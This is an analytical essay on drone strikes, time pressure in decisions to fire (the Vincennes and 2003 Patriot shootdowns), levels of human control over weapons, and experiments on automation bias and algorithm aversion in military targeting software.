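Distance mattered because no American could speak to Ahmadi or his neighbours. A pilot circling over Kabul in a jet couldn't have spoken to them either. The missing protection was knowledge from the ground, which putting the crew in the aircraft wouldn't have supplied.

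US Central Command first said that it had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport. It acknowledged a "tragic mistake" nearly three weeks later, after reporters had traced Ahmadi's movements and interviewed his relatives. If the strike had happened somewhere reporters couldn't reach, it might have stayed in the records as a success. An internal Pentagon study examined 21 strikes in Afghanistan that had killed or wounded civilians, and in 19 of them the first assessments, made with drone cameras, had found no civilian casualties, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*. Crews who misidentify a person before a strike tend to count the body as an enemy afterwards, so the strikes with the worst identification errors may be the most likely to be missing from civilian casualty statistics.

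### Whether governments strike more readily

Civilian deaths per strike can't test Kaag and Kreps's moral hazard argument, because they don't show whether a strike would have happened without a drone. Ann Rogers applies a similar argument to Gaza in an essay that Geographical Imaginations quotes. She says drones extend war over a longer period and a wider area, bring more potential targets into view, and are more likely to be used because they carry little risk.

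Remote weapons may also keep some conflicts from escalating. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who wrote a book on drones and escalation, cites the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. The Soviets captured its pilot, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. "Had that been a drone, it's very likely the summit would have continued," he says in an article carried by SpaceWar. He doesn't claim that drones prevent war. A government could send drones more often because losing one matters little, while its rival could retaliate less for the same reason.

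Survey experiments test one step in the moral hazard argument, the claim that voters object less to force when it endangers fewer of their own troops. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke gave Americans descriptions of military operations that differed in details such as whether the attack used drones or ground troops. They assigned the descriptions at random, so differences in support could be traced to those details. People tended to be more willing to support an attack with drones than one with ground troops, though the purpose of the operation also affected support.

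This supports the idea that low risk makes force more acceptable. But a preference for drones over infantry is weak evidence about whether the pilot should be in the aircraft, since a crewed jet over undefended territory is fairly safe too. The participants were also judging imaginary operations. A president deciding whether to strike has other concerns, and most voters never hear about most strikes. In an early discussion of drones, Duck of Minerva argued that there was no evidence that "video game" warfare made war more likely.

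The availability of armed drones can't explain the sudden rise in US strikes in Somalia, because the United States had already been flying them there for more than a decade. New America, a Washington think tank, counted 51 US strikes in Somalia during Joe Biden's four years as president and more than 100 in 2025 alone, after Donald Trump returned to office. The campaign continued in 2026.

The rises and falls in US strikes in Somalia fit changes in the rules on who may authorise a strike better than changes in the aircraft, which were much smaller. New America counted 48 strikes in Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first term, when Trump loosened the rules for parts of the country. Biden then required White House approval for most strikes, and the number fell. CBS News reported that in early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to order strikes away from conventional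 battlefields. The number then rose again.

The rules may not be the whole cause either, since a president who wants more strikes will relax them. The war also changed in early 2025. Forces in the northern region of Puntland were attacking the Islamic State's mountain bases, and the Islamist group al-Shabaab began an offensive further south, so there were more targets and more local allies asking for help. Software may also have sped up the search for targets, a possibility Airwars has examined.

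Remote weapons could still have made the increase easier by keeping the risk to Americans low. A fair test would compare them with crewed aircraft over the same country, and crewed aircraft took part in this campaign too. On 1 February 2025 the US Navy sent 16 fighters from an aircraft carrier to bomb targets in Somalia. US Africa Command generally doesn't announce which aircraft carried out a strike, so the public count can't show how much of the increase came from drones.

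## Time pressure and the decision to fire

The people who watched the convoy in Uruzgan and the car in Kabul had hours to discover their mistakes. A crew defending a ship against missiles may have less than a minute. A human can still be in the loop, but may have no time to look for evidence or consider anything except firing.

### What a few more seconds can buy

Suppose an officer on a ship is watching a radar track that is as likely to be hostile as harmless. Every 20 seconds she gets another look at it, such as a change of height or a reply to a radio call. Suppose too that the looks are independent, and that each gives a result three times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one. Each look then multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by three:

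| Looks | Time taken | Odds that the track is hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 seconds | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20 seconds | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 40 seconds | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |

With an evidence threshold of 0.95, she can fire after a minute. If she has only 20 seconds, she reaches 0.75 and must either hold fire or lower her threshold. If she lowers it to 0.75, one in four tracks that look like this one will be harmless. With the three looks she gets in a full minute, the figure would have been one in 28.

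The table underestimates the time needed to decide, because real looks often disagree. Suppose each look gives the right answer three times out of four, and the officer keeps looking until one answer leads the other by three. She will still be wrong only once in 28 decisions, but she will need between five and six looks on average, or nearly two minutes.

A deadline doesn't by itself justify lowering the threshold. In the formula W / (W + H), a threshold of 0.95 means that wrongly firing is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding fire. For 0.75 to be enough, wrongly holding fire would have to become more than six times as bad as before. That could easily be true if the track may be a missile about to hit the ship. It is much less likely if the officer is in a hurry because she has 50 other targets to assess.

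### Where the deadline comes from

Once an attack is on its way, its distance and speed determine how long defenders have to respond. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, faced threats that included the FROG-7, a short-range rocket. According to the Arms Control Association, the rocket's flight was so brief that a crew had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage it. No commander could extend that time once the rocket was in the air, though earlier decisions about where to place radar and troops affected how much warning there was.

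A target that is about to disappear also creates a real deadline, but an attacker who misses it usually loses an opportunity. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes a hypothetical case in which intelligence has located an enemy commander responsible for many deaths. A strike would be lawful, but he is also in secret ceasefire talks, and killing him would almost certainly end them. He then prepares to leave for an unknown destination.

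In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The commander's departure puts both advisers under time pressure, but it probably harms the policy adviser's judgment more because no fixed rule answers the policy question. Letting him go might lead to deaths later, but it might also save the talks, and the force may find him again.

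Commanders create the third kind of deadline themselves when they decide how many targets to strike in a day. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a rate widely reported from the war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes per decision, so the time available depends on both the number of strikes and the number of reviewers, which commanders control.

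People set every deadline for the decision to fire except the one that physics imposes during an incoming attack. A promise that a person will approve every strike therefore means little unless commanders also say how long that person will have and what will happen to targets the person doesn't review in time.

### When doubt stops an attack and when it doesn't

If an officer runs out of time to decide, an attack that needs her approval does not happen, but one that she can only veto goes ahead. An officer with only a veto therefore needs enough evidence to stop an attack, rather than the evidence she would need to approve one.

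Suppose software nominates 100 objects, of which 90 are hostile and 10 are harmless. The officer has time to examine 60 of them and judges all 60 correctly. The harmless objects are spread evenly, so she examines six of them and doesn't reach the other four.

| Arrangement | Hostile objects attacked | Harmless objects attacked | Hostile objects left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| She must approve each attack | 54 | 0 | 36 |
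| She may veto each attack | 90 | 4 | 0 |

The 36 hostile objects that she leaves alone under approval can wait until tomorrow if they are parked trucks, but they may hit something if they are missiles. With enough time to examine all 100 objects, she would produce the same result under either arrangement, so the choice between them matters most when time is short.

Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranks human control of weapons on five levels:

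| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
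| 5 | Software selects and attacks a target without a person | Unacceptable |

He rejects level 3 even though it requires a person to approve every attack. He argues that people come to trust the software's choice and stop looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles, and their accuracy fell significantly when the computer's recommendation was wrong. The result is a reason to worry about approval, but it doesn't show that approval can't work with better training, a better display or more time.

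Sharkey has two main objections to level 4. A short time to veto makes operators more likely to trust the software and leaves no room for doubt. A veto also undermines the legal presumption that protects civilians in cases of doubt, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. This legal argument seems stronger than the psychological one, since it applies even to an operator who is alert, sceptical and well trained. Such an operator may doubt that a truck is hostile but lack the time to establish that it isn't.

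But a blanket ban on level 4 would also forbid a ship to defend itself automatically against a missile that will arrive before anyone can approve a shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) slightly change Sharkey's levels and propose more flexible "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task determine what kind of human control the law requires. Such rules could let a human veto suffice against fast missiles over an empty sea, but require real deliberation before a strike on a truck beside a farmhouse. They would be hardest to write for a busy sea lane, where an object flying towards a warship might be a missile or an airliner.

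### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Vincennes shot it down, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers, displays and missiles.

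According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), about seven minutes passed between when the ship first detected the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, Rogers, had by then known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. He had less than a minute for the final decision as the aircraft came within ten miles. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship heeled sharply as it turned at 30 knots to bring another to bear.

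The first serious error concerned identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft replies with a code. Flight 655 was sending a code that civilian aircraft use, but an operator had left his equipment querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left it. He picked up a single military reply, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and reported an F-14 fighter.

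According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence did have a sailor check whether the aircraft was a scheduled commercial flight. The sailor wrongly reported that it was not, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone and the airliner was late. Another man jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

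Rogers had announced that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away unless it turned. When it reached that distance, his air-warfare adviser asked to engage, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. This restraint gained him about a minute and a half. During that time Flight 655 kept climbing, as an airliner would, and the ship's computers recorded the climb correctly. But Rogers heard that it was descending towards him and speeding up. His decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was losing height.

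More time therefore made Rogers more confident in the wrong conclusion. The petty officer who reported that the aircraft was descending had a display that showed it climbing. The adviser who passed on the report had the same information on his display but never checked it. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, the tendency that Arkin hoped machines would avoid. The large screens in front of Rogers couldn't show altitude in real time, and he relied on his team to read the smaller displays.

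The aircraft's silence was also weaker evidence of hostility than it seemed. The Vincennes had broadcast repeated warnings on military and international distress frequencies. But the investigators thought that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the international frequency, and that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Like the driver's errands in Kabul, an unanswered warning is weak evidence if an innocent aircraft is about as likely as a hostile one to fail to answer.

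The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged it no threat, partly because of its course relative to his ship, the lack of radar signals and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. So seven minutes were enough for someone to reach the right conclusion. However, the Sides wasn't in a gun battle, and the aircraft wasn't flying directly at it. The comparison suggests that danger and divided attention did as much harm as the shortage of time.

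Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last of them might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the reports were unlikely to have been decisive, and argued that Rogers had no other prudent course given what he believed. The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer system had been his only source of information. Officers assessing their own armed forces made all these judgements, although the last one hardly favours those forces.

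The official investigation doesn't support the stronger claim in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The system had the correct altitude and IFF code, and people had to infer the rest. The crew effectively rejected this correct information, mostly by believing one another instead of reading it.

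### Patriot in 2003

Fifteen years later, two American Patriot crews made almost the opposite mistake. Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. One crew's Patriot software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, including the missile's flight. The symbol on the crew's display meant a missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and received no reply because the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit.

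The crew had good reason to feel hurried, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and in accordance with their rules. But according to the British inquiry, the Tornado would probably have been reclassified if the crew had delayed firing, because its flight path was changing. The inquiry's summary gives no estimate of how long this would have taken, so it isn't clear that they could safely have waited if the threat had been real.

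Several decisions made long before that minute contributed to the error. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

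That wider picture could have changed the crew's starting odds. Suppose only one in 100 tracks with this flight profile near a coalition air base was really an Iraqi missile. Three looks like those in the earlier example would then raise the probability to only 21%, not 96%. An officer would need seven looks, or 140 seconds, to pass 95%. If the crew had known how many friendly aircraft were returning along that route, they would have had a reason for doubt as soon as the symbol appeared.

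The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. According to a US Central Command summary in the AI Incident Database, one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified an air-defence headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made operators at all three sites "increasingly confident".

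As in Uruzgan, the reports weren't independent. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other. In the earlier example, if the reports together gave no more information than one look, the operators should have kept their estimate at 75%. Counting the reports as three independent looks would have raised it to 96%, above the threshold for firing.

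Human approval did not reliably protect friendly aircraft. US Army guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. Yet Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved an attack on a wrongly identified track. Sharkey uses the Patriot shootdowns, which he dates to 2004, as an example of the errors that occur when people have little time to veto an attack. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so that accident supports his objection to level 3, where a person must approve the attack, better than his objection to level 4, where a person has a limited time to veto it.

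John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who led the army's efforts to learn from the accidents, blames training more than the mode switch. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* similarly notes that the crews did what the army had trained them to do. Ding (2024) accepts that human error contributed to such accidents but argues that the way the military developed its systems set users up to fail. These explanations are compatible, because hurried people fall back on whatever their training and equipment make easiest, which for the Patriot crews was firing.

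Mistakes of this kind still happen. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea, and on 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. Early reports disagreed about whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible for the F-15 losses, according to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), so they can't yet be used as evidence about either software or haste.

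Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655 but would not have saved the Tornado, and telling them to trust it less might have had the reverse effect. A quick, independent check would have helped in both cases. The Vincennes crew could have read the aircraft's altitude in a second or two, while the Patriot crew needed a data link that hadn't arrived. A crew with one minute and a good second source may therefore decide better than a crew with seven minutes whose members keep repeating the same mistake.

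### Testing the effect of a deadline

The crews in these accidents were short of time, but they also faced stress, poor displays and poor training, so the accidents can't be used to measure how much harm the deadline did. An experiment could separate these causes by giving trained crews the same radar tracks with different amounts of time. It could also require half the crews to approve each attack and give the other half a veto. Researchers would need to count both how often crews attacked harmless tracks and how often they missed hostile ones, because a crew that never fired would have a perfect score on the first count alone.

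Psychologists have found in many simpler laboratory tasks that people make more mistakes when they must answer faster. This is probably true of shooting decisions too, but those results don't establish whether hurried soldiers lean towards firing or holding fire. Training and rules probably have a large effect on which way they lean.

Evidence from military participants is limited. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They relied on the algorithm more appropriately than comparable members of the public did, which is an encouraging sign for training. However, the experiment did not compare short deadlines with long ones, and the cadets completed it as a survey, without the pressure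 of an attack.

### Where the saved minutes go

If software can find a target in minutes instead of hours, people could use the time saved to check the target or to attack more targets.

Suppose a team has 600 minutes of working time a day. It used to spend 50 minutes finding each target and 10 minutes reviewing it, so it handled 10 targets a day. Software then cuts the search to five minutes. The team can use the saving in different ways:

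| Choice | Targets per day | Review per target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Keep the number of targets the same | 10 | 55 minutes |
| Keep the review time the same | 40 | 10 minutes |
| Cut the review to one minute | 100 | 1 minute |

The same software can allow a team more than five times as long to review each target, or only a tenth as long. Even if the review time stays the same, the team will make four times as many mistaken attacks unless its error rate falls.

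The available figures suggest that armed forces have used much of the saving to work with fewer people and attack more targets. Kahn and colleagues write that 20 people in an American corps using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. They add that in the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. These figures don't show how long anybody spent reviewing a target. Some of the staff in the 2003 cell may have done clerical work that is no longer needed, but others may have been able to notice mistakes.

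War on the Rocks points out that questioning a machine's reasoning can take up the time the machine saved. A reviewer who receives a finished recommendation may need to re-examine the intelligence behind it, look for other explanations and ask what the software left out. If commanders have already counted those minutes as saved, she will seem to be causing a delay.

The article nevertheless argues that AI could improve review. Software could search for similar past mistakes, warn about effects on allies, or serve as a "live red team", a permanent internal critic that generates arguments against each strike. Such a critic might have helped in Kabul, but it would give the reviewer more to read. It would also add little independent evidence if it used the same data as the software that proposed the target.

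Operators are more likely to use saved time for thought in air defence than in a bombing campaign. Crowe wrote that Aegis's long-range radar normally gives operators more time to gather data and make considered judgements, though this advantage is much smaller near an enemy airfield. Because the enemy decides how many missiles to launch, detecting one 30 seconds earlier doesn't add to the crew's work. In a bombing campaign, the attacker decides how many targets to pursue, and a faster search can simply produce a longer list. Reviewers will then get the saved time only if commanders limit the number of targets or guarantee a minimum time to review each one.

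## Whether people check a machine's advice

A reviewer with 55 minutes for each target can re-examine the intelligence behind the software's recommendation, or she can glance at the recommendation, approve it and use the time for something else. Her choice depends partly on how much she trusts the software, and she can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

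Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both kill people. A reviewer with automation bias may approve a strike on a hay lorry because software has labelled it a rocket launcher, while one with algorithm aversion may dismiss a correct warning that there are children in a targeted farmhouse.

### Why people make both errors

Checking a machine's advice takes effort, and people are tempted to skip it when they already have an answer. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian Army, attributes automation bias partly to people's habit of solving problems with as little mental effort as possible. It also describes a self-serving motive, related to Cummings's "moral buffer". If an operator follows the software and kills the wrong person, the operator can share the blame with the people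 who decided to use the software.

The way armed forces divide work between people and software may add to the problem. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will handle technical details so that people can focus on larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. But errors often show up in those details. An officer who sees only the words "rocket launcher" can carefully weigh the military advantage of destroying the target without learning that the tubes on the truck are drainpipes.

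Algorithm aversion has several causes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research that found people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise and distrust a system after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. People who are confident in their own ability also tend to reject a machine's advice, sometimes wrongly.

One person can both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, so correcting one error doesn't necessarily correct the other. An officer might accept wrong identifications from a system she has used for months, then ignore a correct casualty estimate from a new one.

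The way an institution sets up the decision could also push people towards one kind of error. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If this holds for targeting, an officer who is unsure about an attack has a reason to refuse it if her approval is required, but to let it go ahead if she can only veto it, because in each case she would be choosing not to act.

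### Why a reliable machine's errors are hard to catch

People become worse at noticing when a machine is wrong as it becomes more accurate, although they may make fewer mistakes overall. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

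Laziness is only part of the explanation, because deferring to a reliable machine is often sensible. Suppose a reviewer judges trucks correctly 80% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the software's. The software nominates a truck as hostile, and she thinks it is harmless. If 90% of the software's nominations are right, the probability that the truck is hostile despite her doubt is

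(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

If 99% of the nominations are right, the same calculation gives 0.96. With an evidence threshold of 0.95, her doubt should stop the attack in the first case but not in the second. So a reviewer of very reliable software can be right to overrule her doubts almost every time, but she will then also approve the rare strike she correctly suspected. To catch such errors she needs better evidence, which a second look at the same picture may not provide.

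Often she won't get as far as having a doubt, because she hasn't looked. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors that she checks. The number that she lets through depends on how often she checks:

| How often she checks | Wrong nominations she checks | Errors she catches | Errors she lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 100 | 60 | 40 |
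| Half the time | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| One time in ten | 10 | 6 | 94 |

A reviewer who accepts a machine's advice unchecked in nine cases out of ten lets through more than twice as many errors as an equally skilled reviewer who checks every case.

Reliable software can still reduce the number of wrong nominations that get through. If only 10 of the 1,000 nominations were wrong, even the reviewer who checks one in ten would let through only about nine, far fewer than the 40 that a diligent reviewer misses with the worse software. The gain would disappear if commanders then asked for ten times as many nominations.

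### Following a robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow random advice from a machine. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and then, in a second experiment, with 423 American adults online.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but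 participants didn't know that it was guessing.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58% of their identifications and the online participants reversed 67%. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% among the students and from 65% to 41% among the online participants. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. Because the robot disagreed half the time, accuracy across all rounds fell about half as much, to roughly 63% for the students and 53% for the online participants.

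Participants followed the robot selectively. They were more likely to change their answer if they had been unsure of it, if it was wrong, or if they thought the robot was intelligent. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. People who believe a machine is more accurate than they are should usually follow it when they disagree with it. The participants' mistake was to believe this about a robot that had given them no evidence of its accuracy. The experiment never told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't find out how accurate it was.

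The robot's appearance made little difference. A lifelike robot in the room had no more influence than its image on a screen, and in the second experiment, text-only advice from a machine still led participants to reverse 65% of their identifications. This matters for targeting because decision-support systems look much more like a text display than a talking robot.

Participants also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though its advice was random. A reviewer whose first impression matches the software's may likewise feel that two sources have confirmed the target when she has only one.

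One result supports the view that people restrain force. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies, so the robot was less likely to persuade them to kill than not to kill. This reluctance partly protected them from bad advice, but not enough to prevent the large fall in accuracy.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

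Horowitz and Kahn studied a wider population of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

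People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after an algorithm made a suggestion. People with somewhat more did so 25% of the time, and those with the most did so 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

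These figures measure how often people changed their answers, whether or not they were right to do so. A decision-support system is meant to help people change wrong answers by giving them correct suggestions. The curve therefore shows who relied on the algorithm most, but it is only indirect evidence about who relied on it too much.

The figures also look lower than Holbrook's partly because they include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Across all advisers, participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right at random half the time will contradict the participant in about half the rounds. If nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, participants changed their answers about 46% of the time when an adviser disagreed with them, which is much closer to the 58% and 67% in the drone experiments.

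Participants who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers after an algorithm's suggestion. Those who got every practice aircraft right later changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want help.

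### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to their 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by looking carefully, the civilians followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%.

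Yet when Kahn and colleagues estimated the same tendency with a statistical model, they got 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. The main reason is the denominator. The lower percentages divide by every easier round in which an algorithm gave advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The model uses only the rounds with wrong advice. Since advice was wrong about half the time, halving the denominator nearly reproduces its estimates:

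| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Share if half of those rounds had wrong advice | 143 of 796 (18.0%) | 20 of 258 (7.8%) |
| Estimate from the model | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The small remaining differences are unsurprising, since the model also adjusts for age, sex and other characteristics, and seems to leave out people who didn't answer every question. The higher figures are the relevant ones for judging how often an officer will accept a wrong nomination. The cadets still did about twice as well as the civilians.

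The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that it occurred in 45.1% of rounds for civilians and 44.4% for cadets, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. But these percentages are again out of 1,592 civilian rounds and 516 cadet rounds. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, the 229 cases counted as aversion would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89% of the time. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed, so there was nothing to change.

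Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If their first answers were as accurate in these 258 rounds, about 199 needed no change. In the other 59 or so, the algorithm correctly contradicted them, and they would have rejected its advice in about 30, or about half of the rounds in which they could show aversion. This is a rough estimate, and it would change if we accounted for time pressure, which probably lowered their accuracy. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

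They suggest that military education helps to explain the cadets' lower automation bias, which is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The civilians took the survey three years earlier and came from nine countries, and the cadets were a selected group who had volunteered in return for a small course bonus. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice accuracy and AI background, but neither predicted automation bias on its own. So the study doesn't identify which part of a cadet's background explains the gap.

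### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian study found little sign that trainee officers followed "vision AI", software that detects and labels objects in video. Participants played a gunner operating a remote weapon from 500 metres away to protect colleagues in an area where civilians also carried arms. In each of 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared and eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Each clip had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label.

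The first round had 54 participants, who made the correct decision 77.6% of the time. The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the clips had been too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for 27 new participants. Accuracy fell to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

What the person was holding mattered far more. One set of clips showed an unusually shaped camera. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when a man in military clothing was incorrectly labelled, participants would decide correctly 94% of the time if he held a rifle and 32% of the time if he held the camera. They would therefore shoot the man with the camera about two times in three, and a correct label did not significantly improve their decisions.

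Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clear clips, decisions were correct 96% of the time for withholding fire and 69% of the time for shooting. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the camera. The percentages make more sense as shares of the decisions participants made. On that reading, almost every decision to hold fire was right but nearly a third of shots were at someone harmless, which would be evidence that participants were too quick to shoot.

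Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. They also remained confident in their own decisions, including the wrong ones. Distrust was reasonable because so many labels were wrong, but it meant that a correct label couldn't protect someone whose camera looked like a gun.

The sample was too small to rule out an effect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with no label, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. More participants also said the labels had influenced them when the picture was poor.

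The results probably differ from Holbrook's in large part because of what people could check. The Australian gunners could see the evidence as they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol shown briefly and had nothing to consult when the robot's answer differed from theirs. An officer who receives a target's name, coordinates and a score is closer to Holbrook's participants, while one who can watch the original video is closer to the gunners. The gunners also show, however, that people can misread evidence they can see.

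### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, has the largest of these military samples. It describes two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which the researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

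An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) appears to describe the same research. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. One of the researchers wrote the article, and complains in it that people often assert automation bias in targeting without any evidence.

This result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever software proposes. The participants served in a military that already used such systems, and their task was much closer to real targeting than identifying cartoon-like aircraft or remembering symbols. The result also suggests that people demand more of a machine when more civilians are at risk, as defenders of human control would hope.

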